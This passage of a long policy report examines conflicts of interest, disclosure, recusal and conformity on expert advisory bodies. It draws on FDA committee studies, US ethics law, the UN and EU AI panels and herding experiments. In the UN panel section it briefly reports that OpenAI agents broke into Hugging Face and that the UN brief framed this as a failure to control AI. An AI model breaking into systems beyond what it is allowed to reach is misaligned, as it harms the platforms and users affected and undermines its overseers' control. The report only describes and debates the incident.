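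Smaller studies often find no effect because they have too few votes to detect one. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined 476 votes on stomach and bowel drugs, of which only 33 came from members with ties to the drug's maker. A study needs nearly 400 votes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in yes votes from 50% to 60%. The study estimated an odds ratio of 1.18 for ties to the maker, with an interval of 0.56 to 2.39. That interval is compatible with no effect, with Pham-Kanter's estimate of 1.49, and with a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

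The evidence on panels that write treatment guidelines for doctors is similar. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which conflicts of interest were associated with a 26% higher chance of a favourable recommendation, but the confidence interval ranged from 7% lower to 69% higher.

Undisclosed ties make any real effect of ties on voting look smaller. Suppose members with ties vote yes 60% of the time and members without ties 50%. If a fifth of the members recorded as having no ties actually have them, that group will vote yes 52% of the time, and the measured gap will shrink from ten points to eight.

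Unrecorded ties are common. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined the members who speak for patients and consumers on FDA committees. (Kanter is the Pham-Kanter of the 2014 study.) At 38% of the meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one such member was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and often nobody at the meeting disclosed this. Medical experts can have undisclosed ties too. *Ten Doctors on FDA Panel Reviewing Abbott Heart Device Had Financial Ties*, from KFF Health News, reports that when the FDA convened the panel, it did not disclose that most of the advisers had received payments from Abbott or done research it had funded.

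The most recent overview, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), systematically reviews 18 studies and calls the evidence on members' votes mixed. That is fair, but counting the studies that did and did not find an effect would be misleading, because several of those that found none were too small to detect a modest one. Most of the results fit a slight average tilt towards approval, with a much stronger tilt among members closely associated with the maker.

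### Why expertise is hard to separate from ties

Companies pay people who know a great deal about their products. *Researchers Find Most Expert Speakers at FDA ODAC Meetings Receive Sizable Industry Payments* (Brennan, 2017) reports on 38 experts who spoke for drug companies at meetings of the FDA's cancer drug committee. About 92% had received industry payments, with a median of $35,435. The Searle Civil Justice Institute cites a survey in which about 60% of academic medical researchers said industry involvement had contributed to their most important work.

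A comparison of members with and without ties is therefore partly a comparison of specialists with generalists. Specialists might be more likely to vote yes because they see patients who have run out of treatments, or more likely to vote no because they notice weaknesses in a trial that others miss.

The result can depend on what counts as a tie. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, used the FDA's narrow measure and found a weak link between ties and votes for approval. With a broader measure, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. A broad measure probably includes many people whom companies consult for their knowledge, which would explain the reversal if experts are more critical. The members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than their ties did.

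A 2007 law kept most members with financial ties off FDA advisory committees. Cooper and Golec found that votes for approval then became more common, while members' average expertise fell sharply. If ties had been producing yes votes, approval votes should have become rarer. But the FDA also replaced sequential voting with simultaneous voting in 2007, and the drugs under review changed from year to year, so the law may not have caused the increase in approval votes.

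Ideally, a study would measure each member's skill and bias separately. A skilled, unbiased member votes for good drugs and against bad ones, whereas a biased member votes for both. Kyle and Camara tried to do this in *Experts and Financial Ties*, using a statistical model of voting and detailed data on members' degrees, specialisms and publications. The difficulty is telling which drugs were good.

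Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, compared members' votes with the FDA's eventual decision and the stock market's reaction. When the FDA approved a drug, members with financial ties were about 40% less likely to have voted against it than members without. Golec and Cooper take this as a sign that excluding such members could make committees worse. But bias towards approval would produce the same result as good judgement, because a member who always votes yes will never disagree with an approval. The FDA also knew the committee's vote when it made its decision.

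The market test has a similar weakness. Recommendations from committees that included members with ties surprised investors less often, and Golec and Cooper treat a surprising recommendation as probably mistaken. But investors who know that a committee leans towards approval will expect it to approve, so a biased approval will not surprise them.

### Members of the public who testify

The link between financial ties and opinion is much clearer among members of the public who speak at FDA meetings but have no vote. In the studies covered by the 2026 review, speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. If speakers without ties had a 50% chance of supporting a drug, those ratios would mean a 75% to 86% chance for speakers with ties.

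Newer data suggest a smaller gap. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a study of 1,481 testimonies from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 82% supported the drug, and speakers who disclosed a tie were 11% more likely to support it than the others. If that means 87% of speakers with ties and 78% of the others supported it, the odds ratio is a little under 2.

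Even a large gap would not show that the money had changed anyone's mind, because a company has reason to pay the travel costs of patients who did well on its drug but not of those who did badly. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a drug's maker had flown a speaker to the meeting. These speakers may be sincere, but a committee that hears mostly from them gets a distorted picture of how patients fare. The Mass General Brigham researchers did not test whether the testimony changed the members' votes.

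### Payments that arrive after the vote

A member with no financial ties at the time of a vote may still hope for some later. The FDA asks members to disclose a prospective employer but not payments they expect to receive. Charles Piller, writing in Science (2018), examined 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. Sixty-six later received money or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competing companies. Forty received more than $10,000, and seven of those received more than $1 million.

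The cardiologist Jonathan Halperin voted to approve the blood thinner Brilinta in 2010. Between 2013 and 2016, its maker and competing companies paid or reimbursed him more than $200,000 for accommodation, honoraria and consulting. He told *Science* that no expectation of payment had influenced his vote, but agreed that the hope of future rewards can promote bias.

The later payments do not show that companies reward yes votes, since companies want to work with leading specialists however they voted. A proper test would compare yes-voters and no-voters of equal standing. Medical Xpress (2019) reported on a study of advisers on ten skin drugs, which found that for most of the drugs, competitors made more payments than the maker did. This is some evidence against a reward, although a drug has one maker and may have many competitors.

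Members without financial ties may also lean towards approval if they hope to work for industry one day. The voting studies all compare members with ties to members without them, so they cannot detect a bias that both groups share.

### How much a small tilt can change

A small change in each member's chance of voting yes can add up to a large change in the panel's result. If each of 13 members independently has a 50% chance of voting yes, the chance of a yes majority is also 50%. If each member's chance rises to 60%, an increase about the size of the effect Pham-Kanter found for members tied only to the maker, the chance of a yes majority rises to about 77%. The chance of exactly *k* yes votes is C(13, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹³⁻ᵏ, where C(13, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 13, and the 77% is the sum of these chances for *k* from 7 to 13.

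Usually only some of the members have ties. If three members of a 13-member panel each have a 60% chance of voting yes and the other ten each have a 50% chance, the panel has about a 57% chance of reaching the seven votes it needs. All three vote yes 21.6% of the time, and the panel then has an 82.8% chance of getting the remaining four votes from the other ten. If two of the three vote yes (43.2%), it needs five more (62.3%). If one does (28.8%), it needs six (37.7%), and if none does (6.4%), it needs seven (17.2%). Multiplying each pair of percentages and adding the results gives the 57%.

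| Members with a tilt | Their chance of voting yes | Chance of a yes majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| 3 of 13 | 60% | 57% |
| 3 of 13 | 85% | 73% |
| All 13 | 60% | 77% |

The third row uses Pham-Kanter's figure for members who advised the maker or owned part of it. Three such members shift the result almost as much as a slight bias in all 13 would. A rule that only counts the members with ties would treat the second and third rows the same.

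These examples assume an evenly divided panel. If all 13 members have a 30% chance of voting yes, the chance of a yes majority is about 6%, and it rises to about 9% if the three with ties have a 40% chance instead. Real committees are often far from evenly divided. In Lurie's study, 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous, whereas 13 people tossing coins would all agree about once in 4,000 tries. Members look at the same data and usually reach the same conclusion, which helps explain why removing those with ties so rarely changed a result.

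A member with ties could also persuade colleagues who have none, which the arithmetic above doesn't include. Lurie and colleagues looked for this effect by testing whether committees with a larger share of members with ties were more favourable to drugs overall. They found no relationship, though their sample was small.

### What carries over to AI bodies

The FDA studies compare two groups of outside experts, those with modest financial ties and those with none, and leave out the people with the most at stake. Before 2007 the agency automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, and it later lowered its usual limit to $50,000. According to Lurie, it has made more members withdraw over conflicts of interest than it has given waivers to take part despite a known conflict. He compares judging the system by the members with waivers to judging a sieve by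 what slips through. The studies also leave out the committees' industry representatives, who cannot vote.

The financial stakes of executives and large shareholders on an AI body are therefore well outside the range of these data. A founder's shares can be worth billions of dollars, and $1 billion is 20,000 times the FDA's limit. Such a person is also tied mainly to one company, which was associated with the clearest tilt in voting in Pham-Kanter's study.

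The questions also differ. Approving one drug can help its maker and hurt its competitors, but a rule that slowed all AI development could cost every developer money. Ties to several AI companies would then add up instead of cancelling out. The closest FDA case is the 2005 painkiller panel, which considered the safety of a whole class of drugs from several makers. Its members with ties voted almost as a bloc. However, it was only one panel, and the press reported on it because the result was so striking.

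Developers on an AI advisory body can also affect its advice by withholding information. FDA staff do their own analysis of a drug's trial results, but the members from an AI company may be the only ones who have seen its unpublished tests. If they don't mention a worrying result, their colleagues may vote in good faith that there is no problem, and a study of the votes would show no difference between members with and without ties.

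For these reasons, the FDA's average figures are more likely to understate the tilt among AI executives than to overstate it. But this is an extrapolation, and nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing with the size of the stake. Someone who already has a fortune may care more about reputation than about a further gain, and a serious accident could harm an AI company far more than a delay would. Some developers might exaggerate a danger to hold back their competitors. The AI executives who called for more caution in September 2026 had very large stakes in the industry, so people with large stakes do not always play down the risks.

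Researchers could find out whether members with financial ties vote differently if AI advisory bodies published each member's financial interests and answers to specific questions. If eight members of a 13-member council had ties and five had none, all 13 would need to answer about 60 yes-or-no questions before a study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% of one group answering yes and 60% of the other. Few councils will ever vote that often, so researchers would have to pool the records of several, as Pham-Kanter did with the FDA's committees, and they could not include bodies that publish only an agreed text.

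## What disclosure and recusal rules do

An advisory body can handle conflicts of interest in five main ways. The mildest is private declaration, in which members list their jobs, shares, grants and fees on a form that only officials see. Public disclosure lets anyone read the list. Recusal keeps the member out of the discussion or vote on the affected matter. Divestment requires the member to sell the shares or give up the job, after which they take part as usual. Exclusion bars a person with a conflict from joining the body.

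Stricter rules reduce bias more, but they can also deprive the committee of knowledge. Declaration and disclosure don't limit a member's influence, so they help only if someone takes the conflict into account. Recusal prevents an engineer from swaying a vote on their employer's model, but also from telling the committee that the model failed a test. Divestment ends the financial interest while letting the member share what they know. It suits a professor with a modest shareholding, but a founder is unlikely to sell a company for a seat on a committee.

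### Two kinds of member in US law

A US criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, forbids government employees to take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse, young child or employer. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison. Outside experts appointed to a government committee for their own judgement usually become "special government employees", so the law applies to them. A member with a conflict needs a waiver to take part, which the appointing official can grant by certifying that the committee's need for the member outweighs the potential conflict.

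Representative members, who speak for an interest group, are not government employees. Section 208 does not apply to them and they need no waiver, because everyone is supposed to know whose interests they represent. Someone with a larger stake can therefore face fewer restrictions. For example, a professor with $60,000 in a chipmaker's shares may need a waiver to join a discussion that the chipmaker's own vice-president can join without one as a representative.

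Agencies don't have to review the finances of members they appoint as representatives, which gives them a reason to use that label. In 2004, GAO auditors found that some agencies were appointing people as representatives even though they wanted those people's own expert judgement.

Bodies that advise on AI have tended to seat developers as independent experts. The UN panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. The United Nations says all of them serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of any organisation. The founding order of PCAST, the US president's science council, calls for varied expertise. That describes people chosen for their own judgement, so its members should count as special government employees. PCAST's co-chair, David Sacks, had that status in his previous White House post, and in 2025 the White House gave him waivers covering AI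 and cryptocurrency. The FDA, by contrast, seats drug company employees on its drug committees as representatives.

Even for special government employees, section 208 covers only "particular matters", meaning those that focus on specific companies or on an identifiable group such as one industry. A vote on one company's drug clearly qualifies, but a broad report on AI's effects on the economy may not, so a member with large holdings of AI shares could help write it without a waiver.

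Another exemption lets committee members advise on rules for their whole industry if the conflict comes from their job and the rules would not affect their employer differently from its competitors. The exemption does not cover conflicts that come from owning shares. A salaried researcher at an AI company could therefore advise on safety rules for all developers without a waiver, but a co-founder who owns part of the company could not.

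### The FDA's limits on waivers

In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant at 95% of the 2007 level in the first year and lowered the cap by five points a year, to 75% in 2012. It also required the agency to publish each waiver, with its reasons, before the meeting. FDA officials complained that they were struggling to fill vacant seats, and in 2012 Congress removed the cap. It kept the publication requirement and told the agency to look for experts more widely.

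The cap on waivers probably did not cause the vacancies, because the FDA granted far fewer waivers than the cap allowed and could have used the rest to fill seats. The paperwork, the FDA's own limit on members' financial interests, and experts' reluctance to publish their finances may all have discouraged candidates more than the cap did.

Conflicts became rarer. On the FDA's vaccine committee, the share of members with conflicts fell from 11% to zero, according to an analysis reported by PharmaVoice. On the committee that recommends vaccines for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), it fell from nearly 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The FDA's cap did not apply to the CDC, so some of the decline must have other causes, such as a change in what doctors and officials consider acceptable. Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of the FDA's committees fell after 2007, possibly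 because fewer members had conflicts.

A committee with few conflicts of interest can still be accused of having many. When Kennedy dismissed the CDC committee's members in 2025, he wrote that most had received substantial funding from drug companies. The analysis that put the rate at 5% appeared a few months later. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that such allegations can undermine a report however competent the panel is. Published declarations would at least let outsiders check an accusation immediately.

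The FDA's rules are also stricter for committee members than for members of the public who testify. In April 2025 the agency began to keep drug company employees, who already had no vote, off its committees except where their expertise is scarce. It encourages public speakers to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require them to. Speakers disclosed a conflict in 43% of the 1,481 testimonies described earlier.

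Disclosure by speakers also leaves doubt about whether industry money influenced a committee's advice. At a 2015 meeting on Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women, many speakers had received money from its maker or belonged to a campaign that the maker had helped to fund. These speakers seem to have followed the FDA's advice on disclosure, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*. The committee backed the drug, and the FDA, which had rejected it twice, approved it. Critics still suspected that the testimony had swayed the result, and they could not tell from the disclosures whether it had.

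### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is supposed to help listeners correct for bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in an experiment where students estimated the value of coins in jars. Advisers, who could examine each jar closely, suggested a value to listeners, who saw it only briefly and from a distance. The experimenters paid some advisers more when the listener's estimate was accurate and others more when it was high. Only some listeners learned that their adviser would profit from a high estimate.

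| How the advisers earned more | Average suggestion | Listeners' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4.00. Listeners became more sceptical, and the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate grew from $3.35 to $6.02. That $2.67 increase was too small to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates ended up $1.33 higher than without disclosure. As a result, the advisers earned more money and the listeners earned less.

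Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may expect listeners to discount their advice, and exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel freer to exaggerate because they have warned listeners about the conflict. Either could influence a developer who says, "You all know where I work," and then plays down a risk.

Listeners can also find it awkward to act on a disclosure. In experiments that Sah, Loewenstein and Cain published in 2013, people trusted advisers less after hearing of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow their advice, because refusing would have looked like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, and when listeners could decide in private or change their minds later. An advisory body could easily copy this by having a secretary read out the members' interests and having members write down their own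 assessments before answering a colleague face to face.

Disclosure worked better when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014, advisers could turn down a payment scheme that rewarded biased advice. More of them did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it, apparently because they wanted to be able to say they had nothing to declare. In later work, Sah found that disclosure could also reduce bias where professional norms put the client first, as in medicine.

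These experiments involved small sums and strangers who would probably never advise each other again, so the effects may be weaker in practice. In a 2021 study, Rose, Sah and colleagues told some of about 1,900 patients at a US hospital system about their doctors' payments from industry. Those patients learned about the payments but trusted their doctors no less. An advisory body differs from both settings because its members meet repeatedly and can question one another, so a member who exaggerates may be caught. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but we can't use them to predict how far an AI executive would skew a risk estimate.

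### When everyone already knows

Many conflicts of interest on AI bodies are already public, so a form stating that a chief executive has an interest in AI would add no new information. The UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, set up a commission on AI in 2026 with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, as a co-chair. Common Dreams reported that its first members also included the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg, who sits on PCAST, is well known as the head of Meta.

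Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure can lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest, but a chief executive cannot avoid the conflict without leaving the company. A disclosure rule is likely to have the most effect on the members with the smallest stakes. For example, a university professor who must publish all income from AI companies may turn down a consulting contract.

Detailed disclosures can still be useful, because a member's job title does not show whether the company has an unreleased product that a recommendation would delay, or whether the member has invested in a competitor. A good disclosure would describe how each possible recommendation would affect the member. For example, an executive on a council considering mandatory safety tests might name the company's next planned release and estimate how many weeks the tests would add.

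To correct for a bias, an official who receives advice needs to know its size as well as its direction. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious fault at 1%, and delaying a release is worthwhile above 2%, as in the earlier example. The official knows from the disclosure that the developer would profit from a low estimate, but not how much this has affected the figure. If an unbiased estimate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, the official still can't tell whether to wait. A second estimate from someone who has seen the same tests and has no stake in the release would help far more.

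Recusal would fix this problem, but if the eight members of PCAST with a clear stake in the growth of AI withdrew from the report on AI risk, only five would be left to write it. Those five would know little about AI and might still have conflicts, since the two who run nuclear energy companies may hope to sell electricity to data centres. It would be better to have a narrower rule that lets members answer questions on any subject but keeps them out of drafting and voting on recommendations that single out their own company or its products.

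### The dispute over the UN panel

The conflicts on the UN's AI panel are less obvious than Zuckerberg's. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in Byline Times in September 2026, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed (Ahmed, 2026). The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that sets the panel's rules, requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including professional and personal ones, when they are nominated and to keep doing so if appointed. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, although it named potential and perceived conflicts. The final resolution also limits the panel to two members from any one organisation or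 country. It has no rule on who reviews the declarations, whether the public may see them or when a member must withdraw.

According to Oweke, governments left these gaps because they could not agree on detailed principles. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, all member states meet to decide the policy on conflicts of interest.

A candidate with a conflict may join the panel after declaring it, so the acknowledgement does not show that anyone broke the rules. Nor does it show that any member's judgement was biased. It does confirm that the problem exists on this panel. When Tucker and colleagues examined the panel's first report in July 2026, they found no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and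 colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture.

The United Nations' *FAQ* answers doubts about the panel's independence in general terms. Members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, which "helps to ensure" impartial advice. UN staff do not direct the panel's scientific work or approve its findings. These rules protect against interference by the UN, but they don't let an outsider judge whether a donor's interests matter to a particular chapter.

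One such donor tie is on public record. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit organisation that works on safer AI. LawZero's early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who led an early round of investment in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It is unclear how such a tie would influence the panel's work. An investor in Anthropic might gain if governments trusted the company more than its competitors, while a donor who fears AI might want the panel to stress the dangers. Bengio was warning about those dangers before LawZero existed, so the donors may have supported him because of his views.

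Other international bodies handle declarations of interest in several ways. Tucker and colleagues cite the European Medicines Agency, which puts members' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization, which discloses interests ahead of meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a similar committee with rules on recusal. The committee matters as much as publication because outsiders who spot a conflict cannot make a member withdraw.

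The UN could also have separated the developers from the independent experts. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper from Oxford, proposed a core panel without ties to industry or government and a separate industry council. Each working group could include at most three experts with industry ties. Under that plan, the panel could still have questioned engineers from Google DeepMind or Meta, but readers would have known which conclusions came from people without such ties.

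### The EU's stricter rule

The European Union bars experts on the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, from working for or having a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models at any time during their term. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and must update the declaration when those circumstances change. The AI Act makes the declarations public.

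The EU rule that excludes AI developers would remove at least five people from the UN panel, namely those who work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, which has its own AI models. Several others have founded or help run smaller AI companies. The EU can still get such people's knowledge because the European Commission can require a company to hand over information if the EU's panel makes a well-founded request. The UN panel and PCAST have no such power, so a ban on developers would deprive them of much more knowledge.

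Strict rules can also protect a warning after the panel has made it. The EU panel can formally alert the Commission that an AI model may pose a serious risk, which gives the company that makes the model a strong incentive to look for procedural flaws. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that companies will successfully challenge decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial, as happened in a case about a medicine. A sound warning from the whole panel could then be overturned because one member had a consulting contract.

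ICCL doubts that the Commission can "actively manage" conflicts, as the AI Act requires, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. The EU's ban covers current jobs and contracts, so a professor whose laboratory received a large gift from an AI company last year might still be eligible, and the panel would have to rely on the professor's declaration. But a ban on everyone with any past tie would leave few candidates. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study which found that a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or received funding or awards from them.

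### Five authors with unlisted affiliations

In the same paper, Casper and his co-authors accuse other academics of leaving out their ties to industry. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. Casper and his colleagues found that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies that future AI rules might affect, such as World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai.

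A note added to the article in October 2024 says that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected only their personal views. This note is the nearest thing to a reply, but it is poor disclosure because it doesn't name those authors or the companies. A reader may therefore suspect all 17 authors, including the 12 whom Casper and colleagues did not fault.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests an intention they do not prove. The five people's company roles were public. Still, a legislator's assistant with an hour to read the article would be unlikely to check 17 careers, and a one-line disclosure for each author would have made that unnecessary.

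The affiliations do not show that the argument was wrong, or that the people who hold them oppose regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs and one of the five, later co-led an expert group that advised California's governor on AI. The group's 2025 report recommended that AI developers disclose more about safety and that the law protect whistleblowers. Anyone who dismissed Li's views because of World Labs would have missed support for more oversight from someone with something to lose by it.

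### Opinions, causes and loyalties

Section 208 covers only financial interests, but the UN's rule also covers professional and personal ones. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated when the General Assembly appointed the AI panel. A member whose career depends on a government may find it as hard to contradict that government as an employee does to contradict an employer.

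A donor with a cause can have a similar effect. A researcher whose institute depends on grants from people who fear an AI catastrophe could lose funding by concluding that the danger is small. The researcher should declare this financial tie, just as a colleague would declare a grant from Meta. The two ties may bias researchers in opposite directions, so a body that records only company money will make one side look more independent than it is.

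Opinions are harder for disclosure and recusal rules to handle. Tucker and colleagues observed that the emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk in the UN panel's first report matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The panel later published a brief on OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treated the break-in mainly as a failure to control AI and gave too little attention to OpenAI's legal responsibility. This emphasis may reflect the members' earlier views, but it may also reflect their knowledge, since people who have studied a danger for years tend both to write about it and to recognise it.

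The critics also have interests, some of which they declared. The July article disclosed that Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The article's publisher added that it had received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is also a donor to the panel. Readers can take both facts into account, though neither refutes the criticism.

The same test works in all these cases: what the member would lose if the body reached the opposite conclusion. A member who could lose a job, a grant or a government's favour should declare it and sometimes withdraw. A member who has published a book calling AI harmless, or deadly, might lose face and should declare the book. But having an opinion should not lead to recusal, because people who warn of a danger have often warned of it before, and a rule against members with known views would remove many of the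 likely dissenters before the first meeting. A better remedy is to seat someone who holds the opposite view and ask both what evidence would change their minds.

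## How reputation and careers affect who speaks up

An adviser with no shares, grants or fees at stake can still lose the next appointment, invitation or job by giving a warning, if colleagues decide that the adviser has misread the evidence. A disclosure form cannot capture this risk, because nearly every expert has a reputation to protect.

### Why a rational expert may stay quiet

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained how managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy one another and ignore what they privately know. Their model concerns investment, but it also fits a committee. Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, must each tell a minister whether an AI system is dangerous or safe, and Anna speaks first. The model then has five assumptions, with figures chosen here for illustration:

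1. The system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe.
2. Each expert is equally likely to be able or poor, and nobody knows which, not even the experts themselves.
3. Each expert studies the system alone. An able expert reaches the right answer 80% of the time, while a poor one might as well toss a coin.
4. Two able experts always reach the same answer, right or wrong. In the words of Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, able people observe "a piece of the same truth", whereas the others observe unrelated noise.
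5. The truth comes out later, and observers then judge how likely each expert is to be able. The experts care only about that judgement.

Suppose Anna says the system is safe, but Ben's study suggests it is dangerous. Observers who take Ben's answer at face value will judge him as follows.

| What Ben says | Chance he is able, if the system proves dangerous | Chance he is able, if it proves safe |
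|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" (alone) | 53% | 13% |
| "Safe" (with Anna) | 46% | 65% |

The 53% is the chance that Ben is the able one, given that the system is dangerous, Anna says "safe" and Ben says "dangerous". They cannot both be able, because they would then have agreed. If only Ben is able, the chance of these two answers is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If only Anna is able, it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and if neither is, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. These three cases are equally likely before either answers, so the chance that Ben is the able one is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.25), or about 53%.

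When Anna and Ben disagree, at least one of them must have low ability, so Ben looks less able when he alone is right (53%) than when they are both right (65%). Being wrong alone is much worse for him than being wrong with Anna.

The two studies are equally reliable and point in opposite directions, so Ben considers danger and safety equally likely. His reputation would average 33% if he warned and 56% if he agreed, so he agrees. Observers who understand his position will realise that he would have agreed whatever he had found, so they will learn nothing from his answer. The minister therefore receives two matching opinions that reflect only one adviser's findings.

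Ben might have another reason for concern that observers don't know about. Even then, by the figures in the table, a warning would help his reputation only if he thought danger was at least about 88% likely. In the earlier example of a company about to release an AI system, delay was worthwhile if the probability of danger was above 2%.

In the original model, Ben copies Anna only because able experts tend to agree. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that copying requires this agreement only in a special case, such as when danger and safety start out equally likely. Suppose the two experts' errors are unrelated and everyone initially puts the chance of danger at 40%. If Anna says "safe" and Ben's study suggests danger, the two again cancel out and the chance stays at 40%. Ben's reputation now depends only on whether he turns out to be right, so he gives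 the more likely answer, "safe".

Rare dangers are even harder to raise. If everyone starts with a 10% estimate of the danger, a study that suggests danger raises Anna's estimate only to 17%. That is far above the 2% at which the company should wait, but Anna would probably look wrong if she warned, so she says "safe" even when she speaks first. Asking for probabilities instead of verdicts would help, because Anna could report 17% without hurting her reputation if no disaster followed.

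Real advisers care about more than their reputations, and many would warn the minister anyway. But one assumption in the model overstates dissenters' chances of getting credit for being right. If the company heeds a warning and redesigns the system, nobody may ever learn whether the fault was real.

### Asch's experiments

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would contradict a group that was plainly wrong. He asked groups of male students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and on most rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the real subject spoke. People answering alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. When the group answered wrongly, subjects gave the same wrong answer about 37% of the time, although roughly a quarter of them never did.

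When one other person answered correctly, subjects went along with the majority only about a quarter as often as they did without an ally. In one version, the other dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice, and the subjects' errors still fell to 9%. When an ally joined the majority partway through, errors rose again almost to the level without an ally.

These results help explain why a council's chance of having two worried members matters more than its chance of having one. They also suggest that a member who objects for a poor reason may still be useful, by making it easier for a colleague to object for a good one. An ally who drops an objection late in the discussion may leave the other dissenter no better off than before.

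The effect still appeared in a 2023 replication by Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader, which tested 210 students in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%. Paying subjects for correct answers lowered the rate only to 25%.

Conformity could be more common on an advisory body than in Asch's groups, because the evidence on AI risk is ambiguous, unlike the length of a line, and a member may sensibly defer to a colleague who knows more. Conformity could also be less common, because experts have professional pride and time to prepare, which Asch's students did not. Voting order matters too, and some members of the FDA's committees have described changing their votes after hearing others.

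### How publicity changed debate at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provided a rare test of how experts behave when outsiders can judge them. Staff recorded its meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, members learned that transcripts still existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish past and future transcripts after a delay of about five years.

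Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to sort members' words into topics and compared the meetings before and after the change. All members became subject to publication at once, so any difference between the two periods could have come from a change in the economy instead. The researchers therefore tested whether newer members changed more than experienced ones, because newcomers have more to prove and concern for reputation should affect them most.

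The researchers found that newer members came better prepared but also became more conformist. These members covered more subjects and cited more figures when they discussed the state of the economy. In the debate on what to do about interest rates, they engaged less with colleagues and kept closer to the chairman's themes.

To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how much others later talked about the topics each member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, which suggests that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. But a member can influence what colleagues say without improving the group's decisions, and the measure leaves out doubts that members chose not to mention.

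That loss may be larger for a body that looks for new dangers. An interest-rate committee meets regularly and argues from familiar statistics, so preparation helps a lot. An early warning about an AI system may begin as one odd test result and a hunch. A new member who expects strangers to read the transcript might hold the warning back until it is presentable.

### Do scientists understate alarming findings?

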